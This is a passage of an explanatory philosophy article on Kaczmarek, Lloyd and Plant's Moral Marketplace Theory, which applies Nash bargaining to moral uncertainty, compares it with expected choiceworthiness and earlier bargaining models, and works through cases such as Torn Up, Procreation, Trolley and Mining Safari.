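# Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant on Proportional Bargaining under Moral Uncertainty

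## The problem of acting when moral theories disagree

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what morality requires rather than about the facts. A person can know exactly what two charities will do with her money and still not know which she ought to support, because she cannot tell which moral theory is true. Philosophers who study the subject ask what she should do while she remains uncertain.

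Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, begin with a case they call Torn Up. Jane intends to give away her fortune. One moral theory she finds credible implies that she should pay for deworming pills for distant children, while another implies that she should support local soup kitchens. She is also sure that it is wrong to make a sacrifice that does less good than it could have, so she cannot treat the choice as a matter of taste. After many sleepless nights, she is no closer to an answer.

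Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant propose that Jane imagine a representative for each theory. Each representative owns a share of her fortune equal to her degree of belief in that theory, and the two may trade. In Torn Up, neither has anything to gain from a trade, so Jane should divide her money between the two charities in proportion to her belief in the theories behind them.

In one sense of "should", Jane should fund deworming if the first theory is true, whatever she believes, but she cannot use that advice. The debate is about what she should do given her moral doubts, which much of the literature calls the "appropriate" option. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) count one option as more appropriate than another if a rational and morally conscientious person with the same options and beliefs would prefer it. Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson,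 deny that there are norms for acting under moral doubt. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant set that dispute aside and ask what the norms would be if they exist.

A person's credence in a moral theory is her degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1. The choiceworthiness of an act, according to a theory, is the strength of the reasons for doing it if that theory is true.

### Three answers to Torn Up

The simplest rule, My Favourite Theory, is to follow the theory in which you have most credence. A second rule, Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness (MEC), has more support in the literature. Under MEC, you weight each act's choiceworthiness on every theory by your credence in that theory, add up the results, and choose the act with the highest total. Under the third rule, Proportionality, a theory in which you have x% credence should direct x% of your resources.

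Kaczmarek and colleagues put numbers on Torn Up to show how far these rules diverge. Jane has 60% credence in the first theory and 40% in the second. On each theory, a dollar to the charity it favours is five times as choiceworthy as a dollar to the other. If x% of her money goes to deworming and the rest to soup kitchens, then:

- choiceworthiness on the first theory is 5x + (100 − x) = 100 + 4x
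- choiceworthiness on the second theory is x + 5(100 − x) = 500 − 4x
- expected choiceworthiness is 0.6(100 + 4x) + 0.4(500 − 4x) = 260 + 0.8x

| Jane's gift | First theory | Second theory | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to deworming | 500 | 100 | 340 |
| 60% deworming, 40% soup kitchens | 340 | 260 | 308 |
| All to soup kitchens | 100 | 500 | 260 |

Expected choiceworthiness rises with every dollar that goes to deworming, so under MEC the soup kitchens get nothing. The size of Jane's majority credence hardly matters. Even at 51% credence in the first theory, each dollar to deworming still raises expected choiceworthiness very slightly, so the whole fortune goes there. If her credence falls to 49%, it all goes to soup kitchens. MEC permits a split only at exactly 50%, and then it permits every split equally.

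Diminishing returns can change this. Suppose that, according to each theory, only its own charity has value, and that this value grows with the logarithm of the money given. MEC would then split the money exactly 60/40. A different curve would produce a different split, so Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant regard any agreement between MEC and Proportionality as a coincidence.

Under My Favourite Theory, Jane also gives everything to deworming, whatever the stakes. She would do so even if soup kitchens were five thousand times as choiceworthy as deworming on the second theory. The rule has another defect, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord raise with a different case. Suppose Jane notices that her 60% theory is really two slightly different theories, each with 30% credence and each favouring deworming. Her favourite theory is now the one that favours soup kitchens, so she gives them her whole fortune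 instead, although her doubts about the two charities have not changed. A variant rule that adds up the credence behind each option, rather than each theory, avoids this problem but still ignores the stakes.

### Splitting the money in practice

Kaczmarek and his co-authors report an intuition, which they take to be widespread, that Jane should split her gift, even though that row of the table scores 308 and another scores 340. They acknowledge that two features of the case strengthen this intuition. Deworming and soup kitchens neither promote nor thwart each other, and both theories treat the gift as high-stakes compared with the other decisions Jane expects to face.

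They also point to the philanthropic practice of Open Philanthropy, which made grants on behalf of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and has for years followed a policy of "worldview diversification". According to *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the organisation became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 and still allocates resources across several worldviews.

The original statement of this practice supports Proportionality only loosely. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) used "worldview" for a bundle of factual, moral and methodological beliefs, and he left open how much money each worldview should get. One of his main arguments was about expected value. If one of ten worldviews is five times as good a bet as each of the other nine, and ten times the money in any one area achieves only twice as much, then putting everything behind the best bet yields 10 units of good,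 while an even spread yields 14. A supporter of MEC can accept this whole argument. Karnofsky's second argument was closer to bargaining. He argued that people with different values, negotiating before they knew how much money each would have, might agree that anyone who ended up very rich should fund some of the others' causes.

Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, distinguishes two reasons a donor might diversify. One is diminishing returns, which can justify diversifying even if she is certain of one moral theory. The other is doubt about which theory is true, and Plant thought that neither MEC nor My Favourite Theory could justify diversifying for that reason.

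Coefficient Giving's present policy is closer to what Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant want. *Worldview Diversification* names four worldviews (global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view) and rests its main case on moral disagreements for which there may be no common scale. The organisation says it generally allocates money by how credible it finds each worldview, without converting them all to one metric, and that it has no precise formula. So a very large donor does something resembling Proportionality, partly for the reason the philosophers give, though it does not claim that each worldview's share of the money exactly matches its credence in that worldview.

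### The argument from empirical uncertainty

Unlike My Favourite Theory, MEC can hedge. Lloyd (2022), who rejects MEC, gives a clear example in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*. An agent has 51% credence in one theory and 49% in another. Option A scores 10 on the first theory and −10 on the second, option C scores the reverse, and option B scores 9 on both. My Favourite Theory recommends A, which carries a 49% chance of doing something terrible. The expected scores are 0.2 for A, 9 for B and −0.2 for C, so MEC recommends B, which is what most people would want.

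The more general argument for MEC is an analogy with factual uncertainty. The standard account of rational choice when the facts are uncertain is expected utility theory, under which one weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the act with the highest total. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that moral uncertainty should be treated the same way wherever choiceworthiness is comparable across theories. Propositions can be sorted in many ways, such as into necessary and contingent ones, or into those about biology and those about other things, and the right decision rule does not seem to depend on which kind one is uncertain about. They argue that it would be arbitrary if moral propositions were the one exception.

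People can reasonably assign probabilities to moral claims even if moral truths, unlike tomorrow's weather, could not have been otherwise. The thousandth decimal digit of π could not have been otherwise either, but someone who has not worked it out should be willing to pay ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is a 7.

Their best case concerns Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that she ought not to eat an animal that is a person, but uncertain whether chickens are persons. She has no idea whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about which attributes make something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, Sophie might have reason to spend a great deal on finding out which kind she has before deciding what to eat, which seems bizarre. Christian Tarsney, whom Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant quote,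 similarly argues that treating the two kinds of uncertainty differently when nothing forces us to is "at least prima facie inelegant and undermotivated".

Kaczmarek and colleagues make three replies. The first is that expected utility theory needs a common scale, and moral theories may not have one. A gambler can count every outcome in dollars. But an absolutist deontology sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, while a scalar utilitarianism only ranks outcomes as better or worse, and it is far from obvious that both can be measured on the same scale.

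This matters even in Torn Up. The five-to-one ratios hold within each theory but do not settle how a unit on the first theory compares with a unit on the second. If each unit on the second theory is worth two on the first, expected choiceworthiness becomes 460 − 0.8x, and under MEC everything goes to the soup kitchens. So the verdict of 340 against 308 depends on an intertheoretic comparison, a claim about how large a difference in choiceworthiness on one theory is relative to a difference on another. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord limit the analogy to comparable theories and offer a separate method for the rest, so this reply reduces the range of cases their argument covers but does not weaken it within that range.

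The second reply is that it may be better to look for the best compromise among moral theories than for an optimal gamble. MacAskill himself, in an earlier article, likened moral uncertainty to finding a compromise among people with competing preferences. Lloyd adds a reason to think that moral uncertainty differs from ordinary gambling. Someone who bets repeatedly on a die can expect her wins and losses to average out, so maximising expected utility will almost certainly beat any other policy in the long run. But moral bets do not average out, because a theory that is false today will be false in every later case of the same type.

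That difference is real, but the π example weakens its force. Repeated bets on the same digit also win or lose together, and ten cents still looks like the right price. Sophie's chicken raises a further difficulty, because anyone who wants optimal gambles under factual doubt but compromises under moral doubt needs to say what Sophie should do when she cannot tell which doubt she has. The joint article does not discuss her case. The preference for compromise is a reasonable starting point for a theory, but others need not share it.

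The third reply is that MEC conflicts with Proportionality. This will persuade only those who already accept Proportionality, since anyone else can treat the calculation in Torn Up as a reason to give up the intuition. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant want to show that the case for MEC is not conclusive and that an alternative is worth developing. They do not claim to have refuted MEC.

### Bargaining

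Proportionality alone is not enough, because it gives no guidance when the options are all-or-nothing, and dividing resources between two theories might fund projects that undo each other. A compromise has to allow for other arrangements that are better according to both theories. Economists already study such arrangements among people in bargaining theory.

A bargaining problem has a set of possible outcomes and a disagreement point, which is what happens if the bargainers make no deal. A change is a Pareto improvement if it is worse for nobody and better for at least one of them. There may be many Pareto improvements on the disagreement point, some kinder to one side and some to the other, so a theory of bargaining must also say which one the parties will settle on. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash laid down four conditions on an answer:

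1. Scale invariance: a positive linear rescaling of any bargainer's utilities makes no difference to the solution.
2. Pareto optimality: no feasible outcome is a Pareto improvement on the solution.
3. Symmetry: if all the bargainers have the same utility function and the same utility at the disagreement point, they all get the same utility from the solution.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an outcome from the set changes the solution only if that outcome was itself the solution.

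Exactly one rule satisfies all four. For two moral theories, write CW₁ and CW₂ for their choiceworthiness functions and d for the disagreement point. The Nash bargaining solution is the act a that maximises

(CW₁(a) − CW₁(d)) × (CW₂(a) − CW₂(d)).

Each bracket is one side's gain over having no deal, and the rule multiplies the gains. Other things equal, this favours an even division. In Kaczmarek and colleagues' example, one option brings each bargainer a gain of 4, while another brings gains of 2 and 6. The rule selects the first, because 4 × 4 = 16 and 2 × 6 = 12.

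Adding the gains would have produced a tie at 8, but multiplying the second bargainer's utilities by ten would break it. The sums would become 44 and 62, so the second option would win. The products would become 160 and 120, so the first option would still win. A rule that multiplies gains therefore doesn't need a way to convert one theory's units into another's. It does need theories on which the size of a difference in choiceworthiness is meaningful, as the size of a temperature difference is in both Celsius and Fahrenheit.

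Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt were the first to apply this apparatus to moral uncertainty. Their paper, *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2023), is a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. The institute had an earlier version in 2019, and the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* later published it. The paper uses an asymmetric form of Nash's rule, which weights each theory's gains by the credence in that theory.

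The other two predecessors came from the Happier Lives Institute, which researches wellbeing. Plant posted a deliberately rough essay there in July 2022, noting that he was about to start work on the topic with Lloyd. Lloyd's own paper, which the institute lists as a product of its 2022 Summer Research Fellowship, set out a separate and more detailed Property Rights Theory. Plant and Lloyd both gave each theory resources in proportion to credence. Their joint article with Kaczmarek, published in *Ergo* on 6 August 2025, keeps those shares and uses the symmetric Nash product to choose among the trades. The three call the result the Moral Marketplace Theory.

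## How the Moral Marketplace Theory works

According to the Moral Marketplace Theory, a morally uncertain person should imagine a small market and act on its outcome. When she is deciding how to use money, or anything else she can divide finely, the procedure has four steps.

1. Appoint a representative for each moral theory in which she has some credence, and give each representative a share of the money equal to that credence. This share is the representative's endowment, which she may spend in any way open to the person herself.
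2. Work out what each representative would do with her endowment if she made no deals. These uses together make up the disagreement point.
3. Look for contracts that every representative would prefer to the disagreement point.
4. If there are none, carry out the disagreement point. If there are several, choose the one with the highest Nash product, which multiplies the representatives' gains.

Each representative cares about how the person uses all of the money, including the other representatives' shares, and ranks the possible uses as her theory ranks them. She owns her endowment, so she can refuse any contract. Kaczmarek and colleagues took this feature from markets, where people start with property and trade only if they want to. In a parliament, by contrast, a majority can impose its choice on everyone else.

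Credence directly affects only the first step, the division of the money. In the bargaining that follows, the symmetric Nash product gives equal weight to the gains of a representative with 20% of the money and those of one with 80%. A smaller endowment matters only because its owner can do less with it if the bargaining fails.

In Torn Up, the two representatives cannot agree on any contract, because any change in the split that raises one theory's score lowers the other's by the same amount. Each therefore spends her own endowment, and Jane's money is split 60/40.

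That result depends on the lack of a good compromise. Suppose we add a third charity that is four times as choiceworthy per dollar as the less favoured charity on each theory. Giving it everything would score 400 on both theories, against 340 and 260 for the proportional split. Both representatives would agree to that, and it has the highest Nash product. So Proportionality is only the Moral Marketplace Theory's default, and Jane should depart from it whenever some other use of the money is a Pareto improvement.

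### Charities that undo each other

In the case that Kaczmarek and colleagues call Procreation, the default wastes all of Jane's life savings. She wants to give them away and thinks two moral theories are equally likely to be true. On total utilitarianism, the best outcome is the one with the most happiness, so creating happy people is good. On anti-natalism, creating people is gravely wrong even if their lives would be happy. Jane could fund a fertility charity, which would lead to two more births, or a contraception charity, which would lead to two fewer pregnancies. On each theory, funding one of these charities is as good as funding the other is bad. On both theories, she also has some reason to fund the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies bed nets, but doing so would be wrong because she has a better option.

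Jane's savings are tiny compared with what the world spends on these causes, so it is reasonable to assume that doubling a gift doubles its effect. Let f, c and m be the fractions of her savings that go to fertility, contraception and malaria. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest these scores:

- total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m
- anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

Without a deal, half the money goes to fertility and half to contraception. Both scores are then 0, the same as if Jane had given nothing.

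It would not help for the representatives merely to know each other's preferences. The formulas give the following scores for each combination of choices, with total utilitarianism's score first:

| | Anti-natalist funds contraception | Anti-natalist funds malaria |
|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian funds fertility** | 0, 0 | 6.5, −3.5 |
| **Utilitarian funds malaria** | −3.5, 6.5 | 3, 3 |

The utilitarian scores higher by funding fertility whatever the anti-natalist does, and the anti-natalist likewise scores higher by funding contraception. If both do this, each scores 0 when each could have scored 3. Derek Parfit called such situations Each-We Dilemmas, because each party does the best she can individually but together they do worse. A binding contract solves the problem by letting each representative give up her favourite charity on condition that the other does too.

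The contract with the highest Nash product gives everything to malaria. It is worth 3 to each side, for a product of 9. Moving 1% of Jane's savings from malaria to fertility would add 0.07 to the utilitarian score and take 0.13 from the anti-natalist one, so the product would fall. Moving money to contraception would lower it in the same way.

Under the contract, Jane knowingly gives her money to a charity that neither of her theories ranks first, and both theories imply that she is acting wrongly. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should do it anyway. They point out that Toby Ord has defended the same sort of bargain, which he calls "moral trade", between real people with different moral views.

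As with any Nash product, rescaling one theory's scores would not change the deal. (Kaczmarek and colleagues show this by multiplying the anti-natalist scores by ten, though their published working has 30m in one place where it should have 3m.)

### The same case at 80/20

Kaczmarek and colleagues work through Procreation only for equal credences. The following calculation uses their formulas and procedure but is not theirs. Suppose Jane has 80% credence in total utilitarianism and 20% in anti-natalism. With no deal, f = 0.8 and c = 0.2, so the scores are 6 and −6.

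An efficient deal never funds fertility and contraception together, since both sides would gain if equal amounts moved from each to malaria. Here the deal must also leave the utilitarian with at least 6, which rules out funding contraception at all. So c = 0 and m = 1 − f, and the sums are:

- utilitarian score: 10f + 3(1 − f) = 3 + 7f, a gain of 7f − 3 over the disagreement point
- anti-natalist score: −10f + 3(1 − f) = 3 − 13f, a gain of 9 − 13f
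- Nash product: (7f − 3)(9 − 13f)

The product is zero at f = 3/7, where the utilitarian gains nothing, and at f = 9/13, where the anti-natalist gains nothing. It peaks halfway between them, at f = 51/91, so Jane should give about 56% of her savings to fertility and about 44% to malaria. The utilitarian's score is then about 6.92, a gain of 0.92, and the anti-natalist's is about −4.29, a gain of 1.71.

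Most of the money this deal moves was being wasted. At the disagreement point, the 20% of Jane's savings that goes to contraception cancels the effect of 20% spent on fertility, so 40% of her money achieves nothing according to either theory. Moving that 40% to bed nets would give each side a gain of 1.2. Maximizing the Nash product then shifts another 4% from fertility to malaria, because the utilitarian loses 7 and the anti-natalist gains 13 for each unit moved.

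The anti-natalist representative owns only a fifth of the money, yet the deal cuts fertility's share from 80% to 56%. She has this leverage because her own spending would undo some of the utilitarian's, so the utilitarian gains from a deal in which she spends differently. If she could only leave her share unspent without a deal, the disagreement scores would be 8 and −8, and the Nash deal would give 78% to fertility and 22% to malaria. So about half of the malaria grant in the original deal is due to her ability to cancel the utilitarian's work. In Torn Up, soup kitchens don't hinder deworming, and neither representative can offer the other a reason to change course.

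At the disagreement point, each representative spends her money as her theory recommends, so she cannot threaten to do something she would regard as pointless. Each also has leverage over the other, since the utilitarian would more than cancel anything the anti-natalist funded. The anti-natalist's final score of −4.29 is better than −6 but still worse, in her view, than if Jane had kept her savings. Even so, some readers may dislike a rule under which a theory gains influence by opposing another theory, even though it has become no more credible.

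Jane's gift changes gradually with her beliefs. If p is her credence in total utilitarianism, she gives (200p − 109)/91 of her savings to fertility for any p above 54.5%. That is 12% at 60% credence, 34% at 70% and 78% at 90%. Between 45.5% and 54.5%, she gives everything to malaria. Under MEC, if the two scales are comparable as written, she would give everything to malaria until p reached 65%, and everything to fertility above that.

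### All-or-nothing choices

Many moral choices involve nothing a person can divide. In the case Kaczmarek and colleagues call Trolley, a runaway trolley is about to kill two strangers. You can stop it by pushing George, a man with a heavy backpack, into its path, which will kill him. You have 10% credence in a theory on which you should push him, because doing so has the best outcome, and 90% credence in a theory on which you must not, because he has a right against bodily harm that he has not waived.

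Proportionality can't guide the choice here, since you cannot both push George and leave him alone. A compromise wouldn't help either. If you could dangle his legs over the track, so that he survived and only one stranger died, you would still be fully violating his right.

To cover these cases, Kaczmarek and colleagues replace shares of money with lottery tickets. Each representative has a chance, equal to the person's credence in her theory, of deciding what the person will do. Before the draw, the representatives can sign contracts about what each will do if she wins. Each wants to maximise her expected score. The lottery without any contracts is now the disagreement point.

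Mining Safari shows how a contract can remove the gamble. The case is a moral version of a puzzle in which a hundred miners are trapped in one of two flooding shafts, and you don't know which. If you block the right shaft, all of them survive, and if you block the wrong one, all of them drown. If you block neither, ten will certainly die. Most people think you should block neither, even though you can be sure it is not the best option. Philosophers call such problems Jackson cases, after Frank Jackson.

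In Mining Safari you know all the facts. Ten giraffes are in Shaft A and twenty canaries are in Shaft B. If you block one shaft, the animals in it survive and those in the other drown. If you block neither, six giraffes and twelve canaries survive. If you put half your bricks in each shaft, debris washes in and kills every animal. Your doubt is about what the animals' lives are worth. You have 50% credence in Peter Singer's view, on which a canary counts as much as a giraffe, and 50% in Shelly Kagan's, on which it has a lower moral status. Kaczmarek and colleagues set the value of saving a canary on Kagan's view at a quarter of the value of saving a giraffe, and they give these scores:

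| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block Shaft A | 10 | 10 |
| Block Shaft B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

A literal-minded follower of Proportionality would divide the bricks equally, which is the worst option on both views. The lottery gives a better result. Singer's representative would block Shaft B if she won and Kagan's would block Shaft A, so a coin toss between them has an expected value of (0.5 × 20) + (0.5 × 10) = 15 on Singer's view and (0.5 × 5) + (0.5 × 10) = 7.5 on Kagan's. If both promise to block neither shaft whoever wins, the scores are 16 and 8. Both prefer that to the coin toss, and it is also the Nash solution, so you should block neither shaft.

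Both representatives have to make the promise. If Kagan's alone made it, her expected score would fall to 6.5, and if Singer's alone made it, hers would fall to 13.

The article gives the wrong scores for blocking neither shaft. Six giraffes and twelve canaries should score 18 on Singer's view and 9 on Kagan's, not 16 and 8. The Moral Marketplace Theory has the same verdict either way, because the correction only makes the contract more attractive to both sides. But the correction changes MEC's verdict, if we treat a giraffe's life as worth the same on both views. On the published scores, blocking Shaft B has an expected score of 12.5 and blocking neither has 12, so MEC would recommend blocking Shaft B and letting the giraffes drown. On the corrected scores, blocking neither has 13.5, so MEC recommends the same option the bargainers choose.

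In Trolley, no contract can benefit both representatives, because one wants to make it as likely as possible that you push George and the other wants to make it as unlikely as possible. They therefore keep the lottery, which gives a 10% chance that you push him. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves reach the same odds from a different starting point. If the disagreement point is the worst available result on each theory, and q is the chance of pushing, their credence-weighted rule maximises q^0.1 × (1 − q)^0.9, which peaks at q = 0.1.

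### Acting on the lottery, or on the likeliest option

Kaczmarek and colleagues consider two ways to turn this result into advice, without choosing between them. You could run the lottery and do what the winner decides, or you could do whatever the lottery would be most likely to select, given the contracts the representatives have signed. Either way, you block neither shaft in Mining Safari, because the representatives have already agreed to that in their contract. In Trolley, however, if you run the lottery, there is a one-in-ten chance that you should kill George, whereas if you take the most likely option, you should leave him alone. If several options tie as most likely, you may choose any of them.

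The objection to running the lottery is that whether it is permissible to kill someone should not depend on a random draw. If the 10% ticket wins, pushing George becomes appropriate even though you are still 90% confident that it is reprehensible. Philosophers' intuitions about this differ sharply. One of the three authors finds randomising plausible in cases like Trolley, and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

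Repeated lotteries bring a further problem. A comment in the online discussion of *Sortition Model of Moral Uncertainty* illustrates it with two envelopes, one holding $10 and the other fake money. You have 55% credence that the money is in the first envelope and 45% that it is in the second. You can buy either for $1, and you then have a hundred chances to pay another $1 to switch. If you drew lots each time in proportion to your credences, you would switch about half the time and spend about $50 trying to get $10. Moral lotteries might similarly lead a person to a series of choices that is worse on every theory she takes seriously. Representatives who could bargain over the whole series of draws would agree to stop switching, so the danger arises when the person treats each draw as a separate choice.

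Choosing the most likely option avoids both problems, but it can look ad hoc, because the representatives bargain on the understanding that the lottery will decide and the person then ignores it. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that such a theory is supposed to recommend a concrete plan of action, and the lottery does not. This reply is weak, because "roll a ten-sided die and push George only if it lands on 1" is a concrete plan.

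Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant draw the idea from Newberry and Ord's *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), which offers a better defence. Newberry and Ord imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery would decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. Real politicians would soon see through the trick, but one can stipulate that imaginary delegates do not.

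The trick is meant to make majorities bargain. Suppose someone has 60% credence in Singer's view in Mining Safari. If the majority got its way, Singer's representative would have no reason to negotiate, and the giraffes would drown. If she expects a lottery instead, her expected score is only 16, while a contract to block neither shaft would give her 18 on the corrected figures. The same contract would raise the score on Kagan's view from 7 to 9. The prospect of a lottery therefore leads the representatives to compromise, and the person deciding never has to follow a theory she hardly believes because it won a draw.

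This protection for minority theories works only where a compromise is available. In a single choice like Trolley, taking the most likely option amounts to the variant of My Favourite Theory that adds up credence by option. Newberry and Ord call this variant My Favourite Option and reject it because it ignores the stakes. If pushing George would save two thousand strangers instead of two, the theory with 10% credence would still have no effect on what you should do. Under the lottery, its preferred option would have a one in ten chance of being chosen, but that chance wouldn't increase with the number of lives at stake.

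## How it differs from the two earlier bargaining models

The Moral Marketplace Theory, Cotton-Barratt and Greaves' model, and Lloyd's Property Rights Theory can all recommend a 60/40 split in Torn Up. Their recommendations differ when one theory is averse to gambles, when a deal is possible and credences are unequal, and when the person will face further choices.

### Bargaining without ownership

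In Cotton-Barratt and Greaves' model, nobody owns anything before the bargaining starts. The representatives bargain over everything the person might do, and her credences determine how heavily each one's gains count. If p₁ and p₂ are her credences in two theories, she should choose the act a that maximises

(CW₁(a) − CW₁(d))^p₁ × (CW₂(a) − CW₂(d))^p₂.

When credence is split 50/50 between two theories, the exponents are equal, so the weighted product selects the same option as the marketplace's unweighted product would from the same disagreement point d. When the split is 80/20, a 1% increase in the gain of the theory with more credence counts four times as much as a 1% increase in the other's.

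When a firm and a union fail to agree, there may be a strike. Nothing comparable happens when two moral theories fail to agree, because the bargaining is only a metaphor. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves conclude that one should simply look for a disagreement point that leads to satisfactory verdicts. They suggest several candidates:

- **Random dictator:** a lottery decides which theory's favourite option the person takes, and each theory's chance of winning equals her credence in it.
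- **Anti-utopia:** every theory gets the lowest score available to it. This can be an imaginary outcome, since no single option need be the worst on every theory.
- **Doing nothing,** or some other outcome fixed independently of the theories' scores, such as the option that is best on non-moral grounds.

One of their examples shows how a verdict can guide the choice. Abdullah runs a grant programme and is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. He has four applications:

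| Proposal | All-species view | Humans-only view |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Adding the rat experiments as a fourth option should surely not change Abdullah's choice among the first three. But it does if his credences are equal and the disagreement point is anti-utopia. Without the rat experiments, the lowest scores are 10 and 0, and the disease project wins with gains of 5 and 9. With them, the lowest scores are −50 and 0, and cash wins because the product of its gains is 60 × 10 = 600, while the disease project's is 65 × 9 = 585. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves take such cases as a reason to look for the lowest scores only among Pareto optimal options, which excludes the rat experiments.

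The choice of disagreement point can matter more than the exponents. The table below applies Kaczmarek and colleagues' rule to the 80/20 version of Procreation, in which Jane leans towards total utilitarianism. The scores are theirs, but the calculations are new.

| Rule and disagreement point | Fertility | Malaria |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted product, random dictator | 64% | 36% |
| Weighted product, anti-utopia | 43% | 57% |
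| Weighted product, doing nothing | 10% | 90% |
| Moral Marketplace Theory | 56% | 44% |

Kaczmarek and colleagues complain that the earlier model leaves the disagreement point as a free variable. In their model, it follows from ownership. This is an improvement because it fixes the disagreement point before anyone has looked at the verdict in a particular case. But they chose the marketplace idea partly because it supports Proportionality, so the verdicts they wanted also influenced their starting point.

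### The cost of disliking gambles

Lloyd gives a case in which the different starting points lead to different gifts. A donor has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours fighting climate change. If a fraction h of her money goes to health and the rest to climate, the gift scores √h on the health theory and 1 − h on the climate theory. Each theory ranks gambles by their average score, weighted by probability. The health theory is averse to risk, since half the money for certain scores about 0.71 on it and an even chance of all or none of the money scores 0.5.

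Under the random dictator lottery, the health theory has a 60% chance of getting everything, which scores 0.6. A guaranteed 36% also scores 0.6, so the health representative would accept any larger share instead of the lottery. The climate representative is neutral about risk and would accept any split that gives health less than 60%. The weighted product is highest when health gets about 50%.

Anti-utopia involves no lottery, but the curve still reduces the health theory's influence. Both theories start from zero, so the rule maximises (√h)^0.6 × (1 − h)^0.4. The square root halves the health theory's exponent, making the first term h^0.3, so the product peaks at h = 3/7, or about 43%. Lloyd puts this figure at half too, but he relies on a result that Cotton-Barratt and Greaves state only for two options and lotteries between them, whereas here every possible split is an option.

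In the marketplace, the health representative starts with 60% of the money for certain. Any other split would be worse for one side, and a lottery would help neither side, so health keeps its 60%. If both theories had linear scores, the random dictator lottery and the proportional split would score the same under each, and all three methods would give health 60%.

Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should lose money because it is averse to risk. His objection is strongest when every dollar does equal good according to the theory, and the curve reflects only risk aversion. But if the curve reflects health spending doing less good as the best projects become fully funded, a smaller share for health may be sensible.

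The marketplace depends somewhat on attitudes to risk too. Lloyd stipulates that neither theory is risk-seeking. If the health score were h², the health representative would prefer a 60% chance of everything to a guaranteed 60%, and she would accept a somewhat lower chance to get a lottery. The symmetric Nash deal would then be a lottery with a 48% chance of giving everything to health.

When a choice is indivisible, the marketplace's disagreement point is also a random dictator lottery. Suppose the donor can only give everything to one charity or half to each. With the square-root score, the health representative agrees to an equal split, but with a linear score she refuses and keeps her 60% chance of getting everything. So Kaczmarek and colleagues avoid this problem only when the person can divide her resources finely.

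Lloyd gets closer to a proportional split by holding a separate lottery for each indivisible unit. The health theory's share would average 60%, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points for ten equal grants and about 1.5 points for a thousand. A single lottery for the whole budget would never approach a proportional split, however small the grants.

### Does the choice of Nash rule matter?

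In 80/20 Procreation, the random dictator lottery and the proportional split have the same scores, 6 and −6, so the difference between 64% and 56% for fertility comes entirely from the exponents. Both sides would accept a share for fertility between 43% and 69%. The symmetric product gives the midpoint of that range, while the weighted product gives the point 80% of the way up. On a gift of $1 million, the difference is about $79,000.

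The symmetric product is also sensitive to how one counts theories. Suppose Jane realises that her total utilitarianism is really two theories, each with 40% credence, which disagree about insects but agree about everything she could do with this money. There are now three representatives. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the formula only for two, but the natural extension multiplies all three gains:

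(7f − 3) × (7f − 3) × (9 − 13f).

Fertility's share, f, rises from 56% to about 60%. If Jane divided the same 80% among ten such theories, it would rise to about 67%. Her overall credence in utilitarianism and the total money its representatives own have not changed, so they gain only because there are more of them.

Under the weighted rule, splitting the theory changes nothing, because two equal gains, each raised to the power 0.4, multiply to the same gain raised to the power 0.8. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves call this property clone independence and point out that My Favourite Theory lacks it. Kaczmarek and colleagues could stipulate that theories count as one when they agree about all the options. But if one of Jane's two utilitarian theories rated bed nets slightly higher than the other did, they would count as two again, and fertility's share would jump by about four percentage points.

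Kaczmarek and colleagues say in a note that the difference between the two Nash rules is unimportant for their purposes. This is true of their examples, because the credences are equal whenever the representatives reach a deal, and no deal is possible in Torn Up and Trolley. But the difference matters to a donor with unequal credences who wants to know how much to give.

One reason to leave the exponents out is that credence already determines how much each representative owns in the marketplace, so using it again to divide the gains might count it twice. This problem does not arise when the disagreement point is anti-utopia or doing nothing, because credence would then have no influence without the exponents. Still, double counting seems a smaller fault than leaving the exponents out, since how finely a person divides her moral theories is often arbitrary. Adding the exponents would not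 change any of the verdicts that Kaczmarek and colleagues work out.

### Lloyd's way of dividing the gains

Lloyd's Property Rights Theory starts with the same endowments in proportion to credence, but extends them to a person's working time. For example, Kathleen is choosing both a career and where to donate. On one of her theories, the world most needs people like her to do climate research, while on the other it most needs donations to global health. The climate representative can use money to buy some of the working hours allotted to the health representative. Kathleen then spends more of her career on climate research and gives all her donations to global health.

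Lloyd sets the terms of such trades with a rule he calls Position Maximin. It applies only to deals that are Pareto optimal and that every representative likes at least as much as having no deal. Each representative scores a deal by the fraction of these deals that she ranks equal to or below it, counting the deal itself. The rule selects the deal whose lowest score is highest.

In his example, three representatives choose among X, Y and Z, and all of them prefer any of the three to no deal:

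| Representative's ranking | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, then Y, then Z | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Z, then Y, then X | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Y, then X, then Z | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
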